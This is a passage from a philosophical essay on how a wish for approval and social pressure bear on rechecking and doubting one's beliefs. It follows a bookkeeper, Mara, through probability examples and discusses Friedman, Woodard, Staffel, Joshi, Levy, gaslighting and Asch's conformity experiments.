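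Applying Joshi's argument to doubts raises another problem. He advises people to respond to debunking by becoming more agnostic, but Mara is already agnostic, and her manager rewards her for it, so she can't fix her servile doubt by doubting more. She can't simply go back to believing either, because debunking an attitude doesn't show that the opposite one is right. Joshi makes a similar point about a contrarian who rejects whatever his group believes. The contrarian escapes this objection because he isn't trying to fit in, but he may still hold his views for terrible reasons.

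If Mara sets aside both the disputed addition and the doubt, she still has other evidence to rely on, because she knows that she gets 90% of her sums right. She also has a positive reason to distrust her doubt, which Vavova's principle requires and Joshi relies on to keep his argument from leading to general scepticism. Someone who suspends judgement about a difficult political question because her friends admire open-mindedness is in a worse position, because she may have no track record to rely on. Even after she discounts her friends' admiration, suspending judgement may still be the best she can do.

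### How a wish changes the number of checks

So far the wish has produced the doubt directly, but it can also affect how Mara investigates. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, distinguish accuracy goals (getting the right answer) from directional goals (reaching a particular answer). They think a person can have strong goals of both kinds at once. Mara may want the right total and also want it not to be 4,310.

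According to Kunda (1990), people who want a particular conclusion favour the ways of thinking most likely to lead to it, but can reach it only if they find a justification that seems reasonable. Rechecking is therefore well suited to a motivated reasoner, because it looks conscientious and she can do it again if she doesn't like the result.

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published a well-known experiment on this in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reports that they told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some people that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so the same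 result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. Those who got the bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

Waiting longer can be rational, since a person who feels well may have good reason to think that a bad result is more likely than a good one to be a mistake. But the experiment shows how a test can become unfair even if nobody misreads the strip, because people who dislike the result give it more chances to come out differently.

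Mara can do the same with her column. Suppose each check returns "fine" or "error" and is correct 90% of the time, whether the total is right or wrong. The checks are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. To separate the wish from the frown, suppose also that her manager frowns at everything, so the frown isn't evidence of an error and she starts out 90% confident in her total.

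If she plans a single check and it reports an error, she should be 50% confident in her total. Out of 1,000 totals, 900 will be right and 100 wrong, and the check will report an error in 90 of each group.

But suppose she would like to find an error. She checks up to three times, stops as soon as a check indicates one, and remembers only the last result. She now keeps a correct total only if it passes all three checks, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. So she will abandon about 27% of her correct totals instead of 10%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 totals.

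| Check that reports the error | Right totals | Wrong totals | Chance that the total is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Second | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Third | 73 | 1 | 98.8% |
| Any of the three | 244 | 100 | 71% |

If Mara remembers only "I checked it and found an error", she will think the total has a 50% chance of being right, when the true figure is 71%. She could not discover this by examining the check she remembers, which was as careful and reliable as any other. Her motive is useful evidence because it suggests how many times she checked. If she can't remember whether she checked once or checked repeatedly in search of an error, and thinks the two equally likely, she should be about 64% confident.

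The more checks she is willing to make, the weaker the evidence she gets from finding an apparent error. With up to ten checks, she would abandon 65% of her correct totals, and a total she abandoned would still have an 85% chance of being right. If she kept checking until she found an apparent error, she would eventually find one whether or not the total was right, so finding it would give her no evidence that the total was wrong.

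### What a full record changes

The motive stops mattering if Mara remembers every check. One pass and one reported error cancel out, because each verdict is equally reliable, so her confidence should return to 90%. Two passes and one error should leave her 98.8% confident. These figures, in the second and third rows of the table, are the same whether she checked again out of diligence or because she hoped to please her manager.

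Her hunt for errors did harm because she ignored the checks that her totals had passed. Of the 244 right totals she abandoned, 154 had already passed at least one check. If she had counted those passes, she would have kept all 154, and her eagerness to find an error would only have taken extra time.

Statisticians have long disagreed about a similar case, in which a researcher keeps collecting data until she gets the result she wants. Bayesians usually say that her reason for stopping doesn't change what the data show, provided that she reports all of them. Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would mislead people who kept using it, think her reason matters. They would object to Mara's rule because she has to give up 27% of her correct totals to follow it. Bayesians can object too, because following the rule means ignoring most of what she found.

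These results depend on the checks being independent. If Mara misreads the same smudged figure every time, her second and third checks will repeat the first. Hunting for an error will then lead her to abandon only 10% of her correct totals, as a single check would, but the extra checks won't give her any more reassurance either. If the checks are independent half the time and repeat the first the other half, she will abandon about 19%. Her checks probably have something in common, since she does them all herself from the same pile of paper, so hunting probably does less damage, and a good record provides less reassurance, than the table suggests.

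The example also assumes that the wish affects only how many times she checks, but it might make each check less reliable too. Suppose she is so keen to find a mistake that she reports errors in 30% of her right totals instead of 10%, while still catching 90% of the wrong ones. Her total then still has a 75% chance of being right after a single reported error. A complete list of verdicts wouldn't reveal this, because it would look just like an honest one. She would need to know how reliable her checks are when she wants to find a mistake, so her motive would be relevant even if her memory were perfect.

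In practice, Mara can often do better than count the verdicts of her checks. If a check turns up an invoice she left out, she can look at the invoice, and it no longer matters much how eagerly she searched or how many times she had looked before. The calculation matters more when a check leaves only an impression that something is wrong, which is unusual in arithmetic but common when people reconsider a political opinion or their judgement of a friend.

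### Checking only the unwelcome answers

Kelly's defence of motivated reasoners deals with a related habit, examining some evidence more closely than the rest. Psychologists have studied this habit using arguments about the death penalty. Edwards (1996) discusses the proposal that people take arguments at face value when they agree with them and scrutinize the others. Opponents of the death penalty find the arguments against it more convincing, and this tendency helps drive supporters and opponents further apart.

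Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. She skims the first but spends an hour on the second because she dislikes its conclusion, and she finds another plausible explanation for its results. Kelly argues that she may be right to give that study less weight. How strongly a result supports a conclusion depends partly on what else could explain the result. It would be strange to ask her to ignore a real flaw because she found it for a bad reason.

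This seems right about the unwelcome study. But she knows, or could easily work out, that she would probably have found flaws in the welcome one if she had spent an hour on it. Noticing nothing wrong with a study she wanted to believe is only weak evidence that it is sound. If she is aware of her habit, she should allow for flaws she didn't look for, and she can't defend her overall opinion just by pointing out that each criticism she made was fair.

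Mara could develop the same habit. Suppose her manager dislikes totals that are over budget. She has 2,000 totals, half of them over budget, and 90% of each half are right. Her mistakes are all too small to change whether a total is over budget. She checks every over-budget total once and throws out any that fail. She doesn't check the other 1,000 because nobody complains about them.

She will throw out 180 of the 1,000 over-budget totals, including 90 that were right. Each time, she will have had a fair check and good reason to stop trusting the number. Of the 820 she keeps, 98.8% will be right, compared with 90% of the totals that pleased her manager. So she should be more confident in an over-budget total she has kept than in one that pleased her manager.

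But if she estimates from her remaining totals how often the office overspends, she will get 820 out of 1,820, or 45%, when the true figure is 50%. If she checks each over-budget total up to three times, looking for errors, the estimate will fall to about 40%. She could correct for this by remembering how many totals she threw out and why she had looked at them. She could also check the popular totals in the same way. She would then discard about 180 from each half, and her estimate would return to 50%, even though she treated the over-budget totals no differently.

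## The view that motives bear on reopening a question, not on answering it

On this view, a wish for approval can make it rational to reopen a question, but only evidence can make it rational to change the answer. Rechecking takes time, so whether to do it depends partly on practical reasons. Mara's manager has asked whether she is sure of her sum. Adding up the column again will take her five minutes, and he will be easier to work with if she does. These are good reasons to recheck the sum, although neither is evidence that it is wrong.

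On this view, Mara's error in the original story is to let a reason for looking again determine her conclusion. She would have done nothing wrong if she had looked again for her manager's sake, counted every result and then kept 4,310.

Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, describes an "epistemic purist" who draws this line sharply. The purist judges beliefs by how well they fit the evidence a person has now, and thinks that whether to gather more is not an epistemic question. Friedman suggests that Kelly may hold this view, but she rejects it. She thinks epistemic norms sometimes require people to stop checking.

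### Checking what one already knows

Mara added correctly and is usually reliable, so before the frown she arguably knew that the total was 4,310. In a 2017 paper, Friedman argued that someone who knows the answer to a question "ought not to be investigating that question". She reasoned that inquiry takes more than movement, since someone could walk to the stove and look at the dial as part of a dance. An inquirer must also have an attitude such as curiosity, which seems to conflict with knowing the answer. It would be baffling if a man said that he knew who won the 2016 presidential election but was curious who won. Friedman explains this conflict by arguing that anyone who inquires into a question suspends judgement about it.

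*Checking Again* accepts that double-checking can be good practice. Even if your doctors know which arm to amputate, you would want them to look at the chart first. But on Friedman's account they have to reopen the question to do so, which means giving up their belief until they have looked.

In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard argues that people can go on knowing something while they check it. She first sets aside cases in which someone only appears to be checking. For example, Eliza searches her inbox for a cinema ticket confirmation to forward to her anxious friend Sandra, but she is already certain that she bought the tickets, so she isn't trying to find anything out. Gwenyth really is checking when she searches her inbox, because she thinks she bought the tickets but wants to make sure on the day of the film.

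Woodard thinks that a person like Gwenyth can have several reasons to check what she knows. One is to become certain, which most philosophers think knowledge doesn't require. Another is to make a belief more resilient, meaning less likely to give way when new evidence comes in. For example, Sam remembers packing a bottle of hot sauce on Monday and is 90% confident that he did. Looking in his bag on Thursday makes him less likely to start wondering on Saturday, when he leaves. A third is to guard against different kinds of error. Scientists who had seen dense bodies in blood platelets through a light microscope looked again with an electron microscope, which works on different physical principles.

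She also thinks Friedman's view is unfair to careful people. Suppose Alysha has studied hard for a maths exam and has time to check her work, while Brad has studied less and has no time left. If checking meant giving up knowledge, Alysha would know fewer of the answers than Brad while she was checking them. People also say things like "I know I locked it, but I'm checking, just to be sure", which doesn't sound confused.

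Haziza argues in *Inquiring and Making Sure* that one can accept such cases and still think that inquiry aims at knowledge, because it can be rational to pursue an aim one has already achieved. For example, if Beth has promised to wake her flatmate Ann at seven, it is rational for her to knock on Ann's door when she doesn't know that Ann is already awake. Likewise, people who double-check may already know the answer without being sure that they know it, and they want to be sure because their aim is to know it.

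This helps to explain what can go wrong when the wish is for approval. A driver can make sure his car is locked by pressing the button on his key again, without finding out whether it was locked before. Similarly, if Mara wants her manager's approval, she can make sure she gets it by changing the total, without learning anything about the invoices. To make sure she *knows* the total, she has to look at the invoices.

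Mara's wish to please her manager could make her like either Eliza or Gwenyth. She might run her pen down the column for show, or she might really go through the figures because he asked her to. Woodard leaves open whether someone who checks mainly to relieve anxiety, or out of duty, is really double-checking, though she is inclined to think that an anxious person can be. The best test seems to be whether Mara would let the result decide what she thinks. If she would, it doesn't matter that she started checking for her manager's sake.

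### Whether her doubt is real

The American philosopher Charles Peirce thought inquiry must begin with real doubt. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), he attacks Descartes's advice to begin philosophy by doubting everything. Peirce thinks nobody can do this, and that people who claim to are deceiving themselves. People may later come to doubt things they once believed, but Peirce thinks they then have "a positive reason" for doubting and aren't just following a rule.

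In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce describes doubt as an uneasy, dissatisfied state that people struggle to escape, and says that merely turning a sentence into a question doesn't produce it. In manuscripts from 1873, he notes that doubt comes in degrees, which show in what people do. For example, someone who thinks an insurance company might go bankrupt will pay less for its policies than someone who fully trusts it.

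Mara's doubt is real by these standards. She feels uneasy, and she would hesitate to pay suppliers based on her total. She also has a positive reason for her doubt if her manager frowns more often at wrong totals than at correct ones. If he frowns at everything, she has no such reason, even though her doubt is as vivid as any other. Peirce was arguing against doubts that people only pretend to have, so he didn't need to say much about sincere doubts caused by someone else's displeasure.

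An unfounded doubt may still give her a practical reason to recheck. She can't work well while it bothers her, and looking at the figures again may be the quickest way to get rid of it. But since she has no reason to think the total is wrong, she should expect the recheck to confirm it.

### What to think in the meantime

If Mara does reopen the question, she needs some opinion about the total until she has finished. Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* distinguishes the conclusions people reach from the provisional opinions they hold along the way. In one example, a murderer frames Fred, and Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence and is 90% confident that Fred did it. Then she notices that some details don't fit, and her confidence falls to 2%, although she has gathered no new evidence. Her earlier opinion was reasonable while she was still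 working things out, but she would have been wrong to announce it or to arrest Fred because of it.

Staffel proposes that credible evidence of a mistake turns a conclusion back into a provisional opinion. In her version of the restaurant bill, Claire correctly calculates $25 and her friend calculates $27. Claire should now give the two figures about the same confidence. But 50% can't be her final answer, because she knows that the bill determines the answer and that she can do the sum again.

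This view is meant to keep what is right in both main rival views. Steadfast philosophers are right that Claire's conclusion must match the bill, and their opponents are right that she should be less confident for now. Claire also avoids splitting levels, because she doesn't regard her 50% confidence as a conclusion.

Practical considerations can then determine whether Claire goes on. Staffel thinks she would waste her time redoing the sum if the restaurant cancelled the bill. The sleepy detective also should not go over the case again before resting.

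But Staffel requires people to base even a provisional opinion on the evidence they have considered and on how they have considered it. Suppose Fletcher had noticed that the evidence seemed to point to Fred and had at once put the chance of his guilt at 2%, because she habitually concluded the opposite of whatever seemed likely. She would have reached the right figure irrationally. Mara therefore can't excuse a groundless doubt by saying that she is only keeping an open mind. If her manager frowns at everything, she has no credible evidence of a mistake, and her total should stay settled.

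The proposal is less helpful when there is no time to recheck. If Mara has to send the figure to the bank right away, she must act on whatever confidence she has. If the frown she saw was informative, some philosophers would say her confidence should be 69%, and others that she should still be certain. Calling her opinion provisional doesn't settle their dispute.

### When another check stops paying

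Suppose the manager frowns at everything and Mara makes the same independent, 90% reliable checks as before. Each pass then multiplies the odds in favour of her total by nine, from 9:1 to 81:1 and then to 729:1. Her confidence should therefore rise from 90% to 98.8% after one pass and to 99.9% after two.

Passing the first check raises her confidence by almost nine percentage points, and passing the second raises it by only about one. The second check also can't change her answer by itself, because finding an error would only cancel out the first result and return her to the 90% confidence she had when she wrote down 4,310.

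The time it takes to find each mistake also rises quickly. Suppose Mara has 1,000 such totals and spends five minutes on each check. Checking them all once takes just under an hour per error caught. Checking the 820 that passed takes about seven and a half hours per error, and checking the 730 that passed twice takes about 68 hours. If a wrong total takes the office a day's work to correct, the second round barely saves time, even ignoring the time lost to false alarms. If she were checking doses of medicine, a third round might be well worth doing.

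Her manager's wishes belong in this calculation. If a second look would satisfy him, it may be worth five minutes even though she will almost certainly find nothing. That reason would be just as strong if she were 99.9% confident, because it doesn't depend on her finding anything.

Checks help even less if Mara repeats her mistakes. If half of her wrong totals come from a smudged figure that she misreads every time, one check should raise her confidence to only about 94%, and further checks won't raise it any higher. Friedman makes a similar point about someone who keeps looking at the same stove dial and soon learns nothing new. Mara would do better to use a different method, as the scientists did with their second microscope. For example, she could ask a colleague to read the invoices aloud.

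Friedman also argues that there can be something wrong with checking again even when each check is new and informative. She imagines someone who looks at the dial, feels the burner, asks a neighbour to go over, and then sends a friend. This person's evidence keeps improving, but on Friedman's view the person has to suspend judgement before each check, and eventually the evidence is too good for that. Similarly, it would be unreasonable to have no opinion about where your mother is while you are having lunch with her. Friedman doesn't say exactly when the evidence becomes too good, but she suggests it may be when the person knows the answer and is fully aware of knowing it.

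### Doubt that outlasts every check

Newton (2022), in *Epistemic anxiety and epistemic risk*, defines epistemic anxiety as an emotional response to the risk of believing something false. Like other kinds of anxiety, it draws attention to a possible problem and is unpleasant enough to make a person want to reduce the risk. Anxiety can be useful, as when the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh stops operating because he starts to feel anxious about damaging healthy brain tissue. Newton thinks anxiety is fitting when it responds to a real risk and unfitting when there is none.

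After the frown, Mara may fear both that the total is wrong and that her manager thinks less of her. Adding up the column again can relieve the first fear, but it can't do much about his opinion of her. Getting 4,310 again might even make her more nervous, since that is the total he frowned at. If she can't tell the two fears apart, she may keep checking the invoices long after she has stopped having a reason to doubt them.

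People with obsessive-compulsive disorder sometimes check a switch or a stove for hours, and most of them realize that their doubts are unreasonable. One explanation, which Friedman mentions, is that they see that the switch is off but soon can't properly recall it, so they lose what they learned from each check. The psychologists Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt think that checking itself increases doubt. When someone repeats a check many times, her memories of it become less vivid and detailed. They may still be accurate, but she trusts them less.

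Philosophers disagree about what such a person knows. She might know all along that the stove is off and still keep asking herself "What if it isn't?" But people can ask idle what-if questions without acting on them, so the question alone doesn't explain why she goes back to check. A doubt strong enough to send her home again may also be strong enough that she no longer knows the stove is off. Either way, she has little practical reason to go back, because she wants relief and, if van den Hout and Kindt are right, another check will leave her less sure.

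Mara's unease over one column of figures is nothing like a disorder, but the comparison suggests a way to test it. If her total passes several different checks and she is exactly as uneasy as before, her unease isn't responding to what she finds. It probably has some other source, and she would do better to ask her manager what is bothering him.

### Whether reopening already weakens the belief

Friedman's account creates a problem for the view that motives bear only on whether to check. If Mara can't really recheck without suspending judgement, then any reason to recheck is also a reason to give up her belief for a while. Her manager's approval would then affect what she believes as well as whether she rechecks.

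One possible answer is to accept this but limit how far it applies. Friedman thinks the same evidence can sometimes justify either believing something or suspending judgement about it. If Mara's evidence is like this, it isn't irrational for her to suspend judgement in order to check, even if she checks only because her manager asked. If her evidence is too strong to justify suspending judgement, her manager's wishes can't make it reasonable. The motive therefore has a small influence on her beliefs, but only where the evidence leaves her a choice.

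Woodard denies that inquiry requires suspending judgement. She thinks it requires only a kind of openness, such as being willing to be proved wrong, and that people can be open in this way about things they believe. This seems right for Mara, whose confidence doesn't have to change until she gets a result. She can stay 90% confident while she adds, then move to 98.8% if the total passes or 50% if it fails. Friedman doubts that levels of confidence fully capture what happens when people reopen a question. Even if they don't, it is hard to see why starting the check should make 4,310 less likely to be correct.

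The social motive also doesn't make the result less informative, provided that Mara checks fairly. If her penalty for each total is the squared distance between her confidence and the truth, she would incur 90 penalty points over 1,000 totals by staying at 90% without checking. Checking each total once and responding properly to the result would reduce this to about 55, whether she checks out of curiosity or to keep the peace.

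Another version of the objection appeals to what is at stake. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that a person knows something only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true. Woodard illustrates this with LeBron, a traveller who thinks that the train to Manhattan leaves from platform A. Getting on the wrong train would be slightly annoying, but checking would be even less trouble, so he prefers to check. If he took his belief for granted, he wouldn't bother. On Fantl and McGrath's principle, he therefore doesn't know that the train leaves from platform A.

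By this test, a fear of error threatens Mara's knowledge more than a wish to please does. If she rechecks only because the total might be wrong, she is in LeBron's position, since she would have no reason to check if she took it for granted that the total was right. But if she rechecks to satisfy her manager, she has just as much reason to check when the total is right, so her willingness to check doesn't show that she fails to know it.

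The case is harder if she reopens the question but doesn't get to check. Suppose her manager frowns at everything, she agrees to look again, and then the office closes. If she leaves with no opinion about the total, the only cause will be her wish to please him. She had a good reason to plan a check, but she hasn't done it yet, so her evidence is the same as before he walked over. She should still be 90% confident in 4,310, and if anyone asks, she can give that figure and say she plans to check it in the morning.

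## How much evidence social pressure carries, and what people respond to

The manager's displeasure gives Mara a reason to doubt her total only if he is more likely to frown at a wrong total than at a right one. So far the story has included those probabilities. In real life people have to estimate them, often while several others are disapproving at once and the rest are saying nothing.

It doesn't matter in itself that a reason for doubt comes from another person. Madison, in *On Social Defeat*, imagines believing that a colleague will be in the office all day, then hearing from someone reliable that the colleague has just boarded a bus. Madison regards this news as an ordinary defeater that happens to come from a person. By the same reasoning, a frown gives Mara no more reason to doubt her sum than a warning light on her desk would, if the light came on as often as the frown appears for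 the same totals.

Disagreement from several people can be strong evidence if each has looked at the figures and reached a judgement separately. Suppose that Mara's manager and two of her colleagues each challenge 80% of wrong totals and 20% of right ones, independently of one another. One challenge should lower her confidence in her total from 90% to 69%, but three should lower it to about 12%. If the colleagues object only because the manager did, she should stay at 69%, however many of them join in. If all three would have objected to 4,310 whether or not it was right, perhaps because it means cancelling the office party, she should stay at 90%.

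A challenger's failure to point to a mistake is also evidence, because someone who spots a missing invoice will usually mention it. Suppose the manager challenges 80% of wrong totals, as before, but in half of those cases he can point to the mistake and does. Out of 1,000 totals, he will say only "Are you sure?" about 180 right ones and 40 wrong ones. A total challenged only in this way is about 82% likely to be right.

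A wish for approval can also stop someone from taking in good evidence. Madison quotes Hilary Kornblith's example of Jones, a young physicist so eager for praise that he pays no attention when a senior colleague raises a devastating objection to his paper. Kornblith thinks Jones is no longer justified in believing what the paper says, even though he hasn't taken in the objection. Mara would be in his position if she wanted her manager to admire her arithmetic so much that she stopped listening when he named the invoice she had missed.

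### Evidence that people keep to themselves

Social pressure can also affect what evidence people hear. Joshi argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* that if people are under pressure not to share evidence against a claim, everyone who knows about the pressure has a reason to be less confident in the claim. He calls the pressure a partial defeater because it lowers the confidence one should have without always requiring one to give up the belief. Further information can cancel its effect.

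In his main example, three engineers look after a dam. They all know that it is made of the proper materials and that its structure is sound. One of them also knows that rainfall has been unusually high, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that maintenance of the outlet pipe has been poor. If all five facts carry equal weight, each engineer has two reasons to think the dam will hold and one to think it will break, so each can reasonably conclude that it will hold. But together they have three reasons to think it will break and only two to think it will hold. They never find this out, because local politicians are proud of the dam and nobody wants to cast doubt on it.

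Joshi thinks an engineer who knows about the pressure should be less confident in the dam than her own three facts would suggest. She may be the only one with bad news, but she can't infer this from the others' silence, since they would have kept quiet whether or not they had bad news too.

He uses a jar of 100 marbles to explain why this differs from ordinary ignorance. You shake the jar, take ten marbles from the top, and get eight blue and two red. You can be fairly confident that most of the marbles are blue, although you haven't seen the other 90. Then you learn that the red marbles are heavier and tend to sink. You now have much less reason to think that most are blue. If the red ones are heavy enough, you might conclude that most are red, because two reached the top despite their weight. If the red marbles also contain iron and there is a magnet above the jar, the two effects might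 cancel out, but you would need to know roughly how strong each one was to go back to your first opinion.

Joshi discusses beliefs that social pressure protects. In Mara's office the pressure might work against her belief, and his argument would then apply in reverse, although he doesn't discuss such a case. Suppose a colleague has also added up the column and would never defend a wrong total. If he speaks up for 80% of right totals, then out of 1,000 totals, 900 of them right, he will say nothing about 180 right ones and 100 wrong ones. His silence should therefore lower Mara's confidence from 90% to 64%. But if the manager punishes anyone who takes her side, and the colleague therefore defends only 10% of right totals, he will say nothing about 810 right ones and 100 wrong ones, and his silence should lower her confidence only to 89%.

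If Mara's colleagues would suffer for defending her total, their silence is only weak evidence against it. Their silence isn't evidence for the total either, so she would be wrong to conclude that the whole office secretly agreed with her.

The engineers and Mara know about the pressure. It is more controversial whether other people's evidence can matter to someone who doesn't know it exists. Madison discusses Gilbert Harman's case of Jill, who reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated but hasn't heard the false denials since broadcast on national television. Harman thinks she doesn't know that the leader is dead. Madison replies that she probably does know, and was just lucky to pick up the newspaper. If she doesn't, he thinks this is because she could so easily have formed a false belief, and that explanation isn't essentially social. Joshi's argument avoids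 this dispute because it starts from the engineer's awareness that others have a reason to keep quiet.

### Whether pressure can keep out bad evidence

Evidence can be misleading, and people often weigh it badly. If social pressure discourages people from passing on conspiracy theories and worthless studies, everyone else's beliefs may become more accurate. In that case, pressure against disputing a claim might be no reason to doubt the claim.

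Joshi accepts that this sometimes happens, but thinks it is usually a coincidence. He draws on the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who described a "spiral of silence" in which people watch which opinions are gaining ground because they are afraid of isolation. Those who think they are losing go quiet, which makes their side look weaker still. The winning side may simply be louder or better organized. Joshi compares the result to a ship that sets out for Bermuda without a compass and drifts with the wind. When it reaches land, the crew shouldn't be very confident that they are in Bermuda.

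He also thinks people are better at judging the evidence in front of them than at judging what others ought not to hear. Suppose Carol firmly believes that a claim is false, Benazir has evidence that it is true, and Arturo is undecided. Carol uses her influence to keep Benazir quiet. Since people tend to go easy on arguments for what they already believe, Arturo is probably a better judge of Benazir's evidence than Carol is. Even if Carol is perfectly rational, she doesn't know everything that Arturo knows. Benazir's evidence might support the claim when combined with Arturo's, even if it doesn't when combined with Carol's.

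Joshi recognizes that this reply is weaker if Carol is an expert and Arturo is not. He takes an example from Endre Begby, in which a small study appears to link a vaccine to autism. A medical expert knows that larger and better analyses have found no link, and can warn people about the study before they see it. If someone ignores the warning and keeps spreading the study, pressure on him to stop may well do more good than harm.

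But experts can be under pressure too, like the three engineers. Joshi imagines a dictatorship called Utopia, where economists who report bad news disappear. The remaining economists publish impressive graphs of a booming economy. A citizen who can't find a mistake in the graphs should still distrust them, though she can trust the country's meteorologists, because the regime doesn't care what they say about the weather. Joshi suggests asking whether people suffer for the quality of their evidence or for its conclusion. Losing a job over sloppy statistics is different from losing it over a sound study with an unpopular result.

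In Mara's office, then, a manager who scolds people for careless adding is less worrying than one who scolds them for totals over budget. Her colleagues may find it hard to tell which kind they have, since a manager who dislikes a total is likely to blame carelessness. Joshi's rule of thumb is to be most suspicious when people care emotionally about the answer.

### Relying on what others would have said

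In a later paper, Joshi also argues that experts must publicly answer even poor objections to their views. People outside a field can't tell good objections from bad ones, so they can trust the experts only if they see the experts answer both.

In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) replies that this would make trust impossible. If people can't judge the objections, they can't judge the answers either, and an evasive answer may impress them as much as a good one. He thinks they can instead rely on a thought he adapts from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg: "If that were a good objection, it would have been appropriately addressed by now." This is reasonable only if the experts would have dealt with the objection if it deserved an answer and changed their minds if it was good enough, and if the news would have reached the public.

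The last condition limits how far the idea applies. Suppose a video claims that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, rather than 2.5 to 4. Levy wouldn't dismiss this by saying he would have heard about it if it were true, because no newspaper would report such a small revision, though he would have heard if climate scientists had stopped believing in global warming.

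In his 2021 book *Bad Beliefs*, Levy makes a broader case for relying on social cues, such as what other people believe and whom they trust. He argues that people who take their opinions from those around them are often responding sensibly to evidence, and that when they go wrong, it is largely because their surroundings are full of misleading cues. If he is right, not every belief that someone picks up from her friends is a sign of weakness.

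The drawback is that a person can't always tell whether Levy's conditions hold. Someone who dismisses a good objection to bad science may be reasoning exactly like someone who dismisses a bad objection to good science. Levy admits this, and says we have to live with it because nobody can do without trusting experts. His conditions also fail in Utopia, where a citizen might wrongly assume that she would have heard about a recession. So his view is compatible with much of Joshi's original argument about pressure, which helps to explain when silence shouldn't reassure us. Mara reasons much as Levy does when she is reassured that her manager hasn't named a mistake, but this would be poor reasoning if he never named mistakes.

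### When someone manufactures the doubt

Gaslighting is manipulation intended to make someone distrust her own memory, perception or judgement. The name comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband hides things around the house and persuades his wife that she took them and forgot. Gaslighting is a hard case for any view on which people should take evidence of their own unreliability seriously, because the manipulator produces that evidence on purpose.

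Suppose Mara's manager wants her to resign. On five of her next ten sheets, he waits until she has added up the column, then slips another invoice into the pile and "finds" it in front of her. All ten of her totals were correct for the invoices she had, but as far as she can tell, she has started to miss invoices half the time.

If she has no reason to distrust her manager, she now has good evidence that she is unreliable, and under an independence principle, she should be much less confident in her next total. Accepting this doesn't mean siding with the manipulator, because it implies only that her doubt is warranted by the information she has, which her manager has tampered with. The steadfast view protects her less than one might expect, because he is attacking her memory of what was on the desk, not her arithmetic, and Titelbaum's argument doesn't cover mistakes of memory.

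The pattern might make her suspicious. Someone who gets 90% of her sums right would make five or more mistakes in ten only about once in 600 times, so something has probably changed, either her carefulness or her manager's honesty. Suppose she thought beforehand that she was 20 times as likely to become careless as he was to tamper with her work, and that either would explain the five bad sheets equally well. She should still think her own carelessness 20 times as likely. It is more reasonable for her to blame herself the more decent she believes him to be.

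She needs evidence that he doesn't control. She could photograph each pile before handing it over, or ask a colleague to count the invoices. A determined manipulator will try to prevent this, for instance by telling her that her colleagues are tired of covering for her. If he also frightens them into silence, he is both planting evidence against her and suppressing evidence in her favour.

In a much cruder form of gaslighting, the manager might leave the invoices alone and just keep telling Mara that she is hopeless with figures. Hearing him repeat this gives her little new evidence, and her record is as good as ever. If she starts to believe him because she can't bear to lose his good opinion, her doubt is poorly founded, although we would blame him for it much more readily than we would blame her.

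The manager's motive is also evidence. Once Mara learns that he wants her to doubt herself whether or not her totals are correct, she has reason to discount both his opinion and the invoices he claims to have found. Until then, she may be responding well to bad evidence, giving in to a wish for approval, or both.

### What people say when everyone else is wrong

Psychologists have studied pressure mostly in situations where they know the right answer and arrange for a group to give a wrong one. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people sat in a group and took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. All but one of the group were secretly working for Asch. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) describes the best-known version, in which the others unanimously gave a wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The line they chose differed from the standard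 by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, and people who judged the lines without this pressure made almost no mistakes. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the trials on which the group was wrong.

It isn't obvious that they were irrational. If several people with normal eyesight all see something different from you, that is usually good evidence that you are mistaken. But the task was very easy, and people who answer aloud in turn may be copying one another.

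The wrong answers alone don't show what the participants believed. When Asch interviewed them afterwards, he found that some had changed their minds because they decided the group must be right. Others had been sure of their own answer all along and had complied only to avoid standing out. A few seemed to have actually seen the lines as the group described them.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate these possibilities in 1955 by comparing people who answered face to face with people who answered anonymously from separate booths. People in the booths conformed less often, which suggests that some of the face-to-face conformity was for show. But they still gave some wrong answers that they would rarely have given alone. They may have been treating the group's answers as information, though they might also have cared what the experimenter thought of them. People conformed less if they first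 wrote down their own answer, and more if the most accurate group would win a prize. The prize gave them a reason to want correct answers, but also a reason not to let the group down.

In other studies that compare public and private answers, the participant answers in private while everyone else answers aloud. Sowden and colleagues point out that this unusual arrangement might itself affect the answers. These studies also use different people for the public and private conditions, so they may miss small differences that would show up if the same people answered both ways.

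Bond and Smith combined the results of 133 experiments with Asch's task, involving 4,627 people in 17 countries. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and tended to be higher in countries that place more value on the group than on the individual. The difference between countries fits their view that conformity in these experiments is mainly public compliance, because people who care more about harmony have more reason to avoid awkward disagreement. But people in those countries might also be more willing to believe what others tell them, and we can't tell from the number of wrong answers which explanation is correct.

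Asch found very little conformity when one or two people disagreed with the participant, a sharp rise with three, and no further rise with more. If participants had regarded the others as independent witnesses, a fourth or fifth should have made them less sure of what they saw. The levelling off suggests that they were responding to unanimity itself, or that they suspected the later speakers of copying. However, Bond and Smith note that later researchers have disputed Asch's conclusion that increasing the group beyond three makes no difference.

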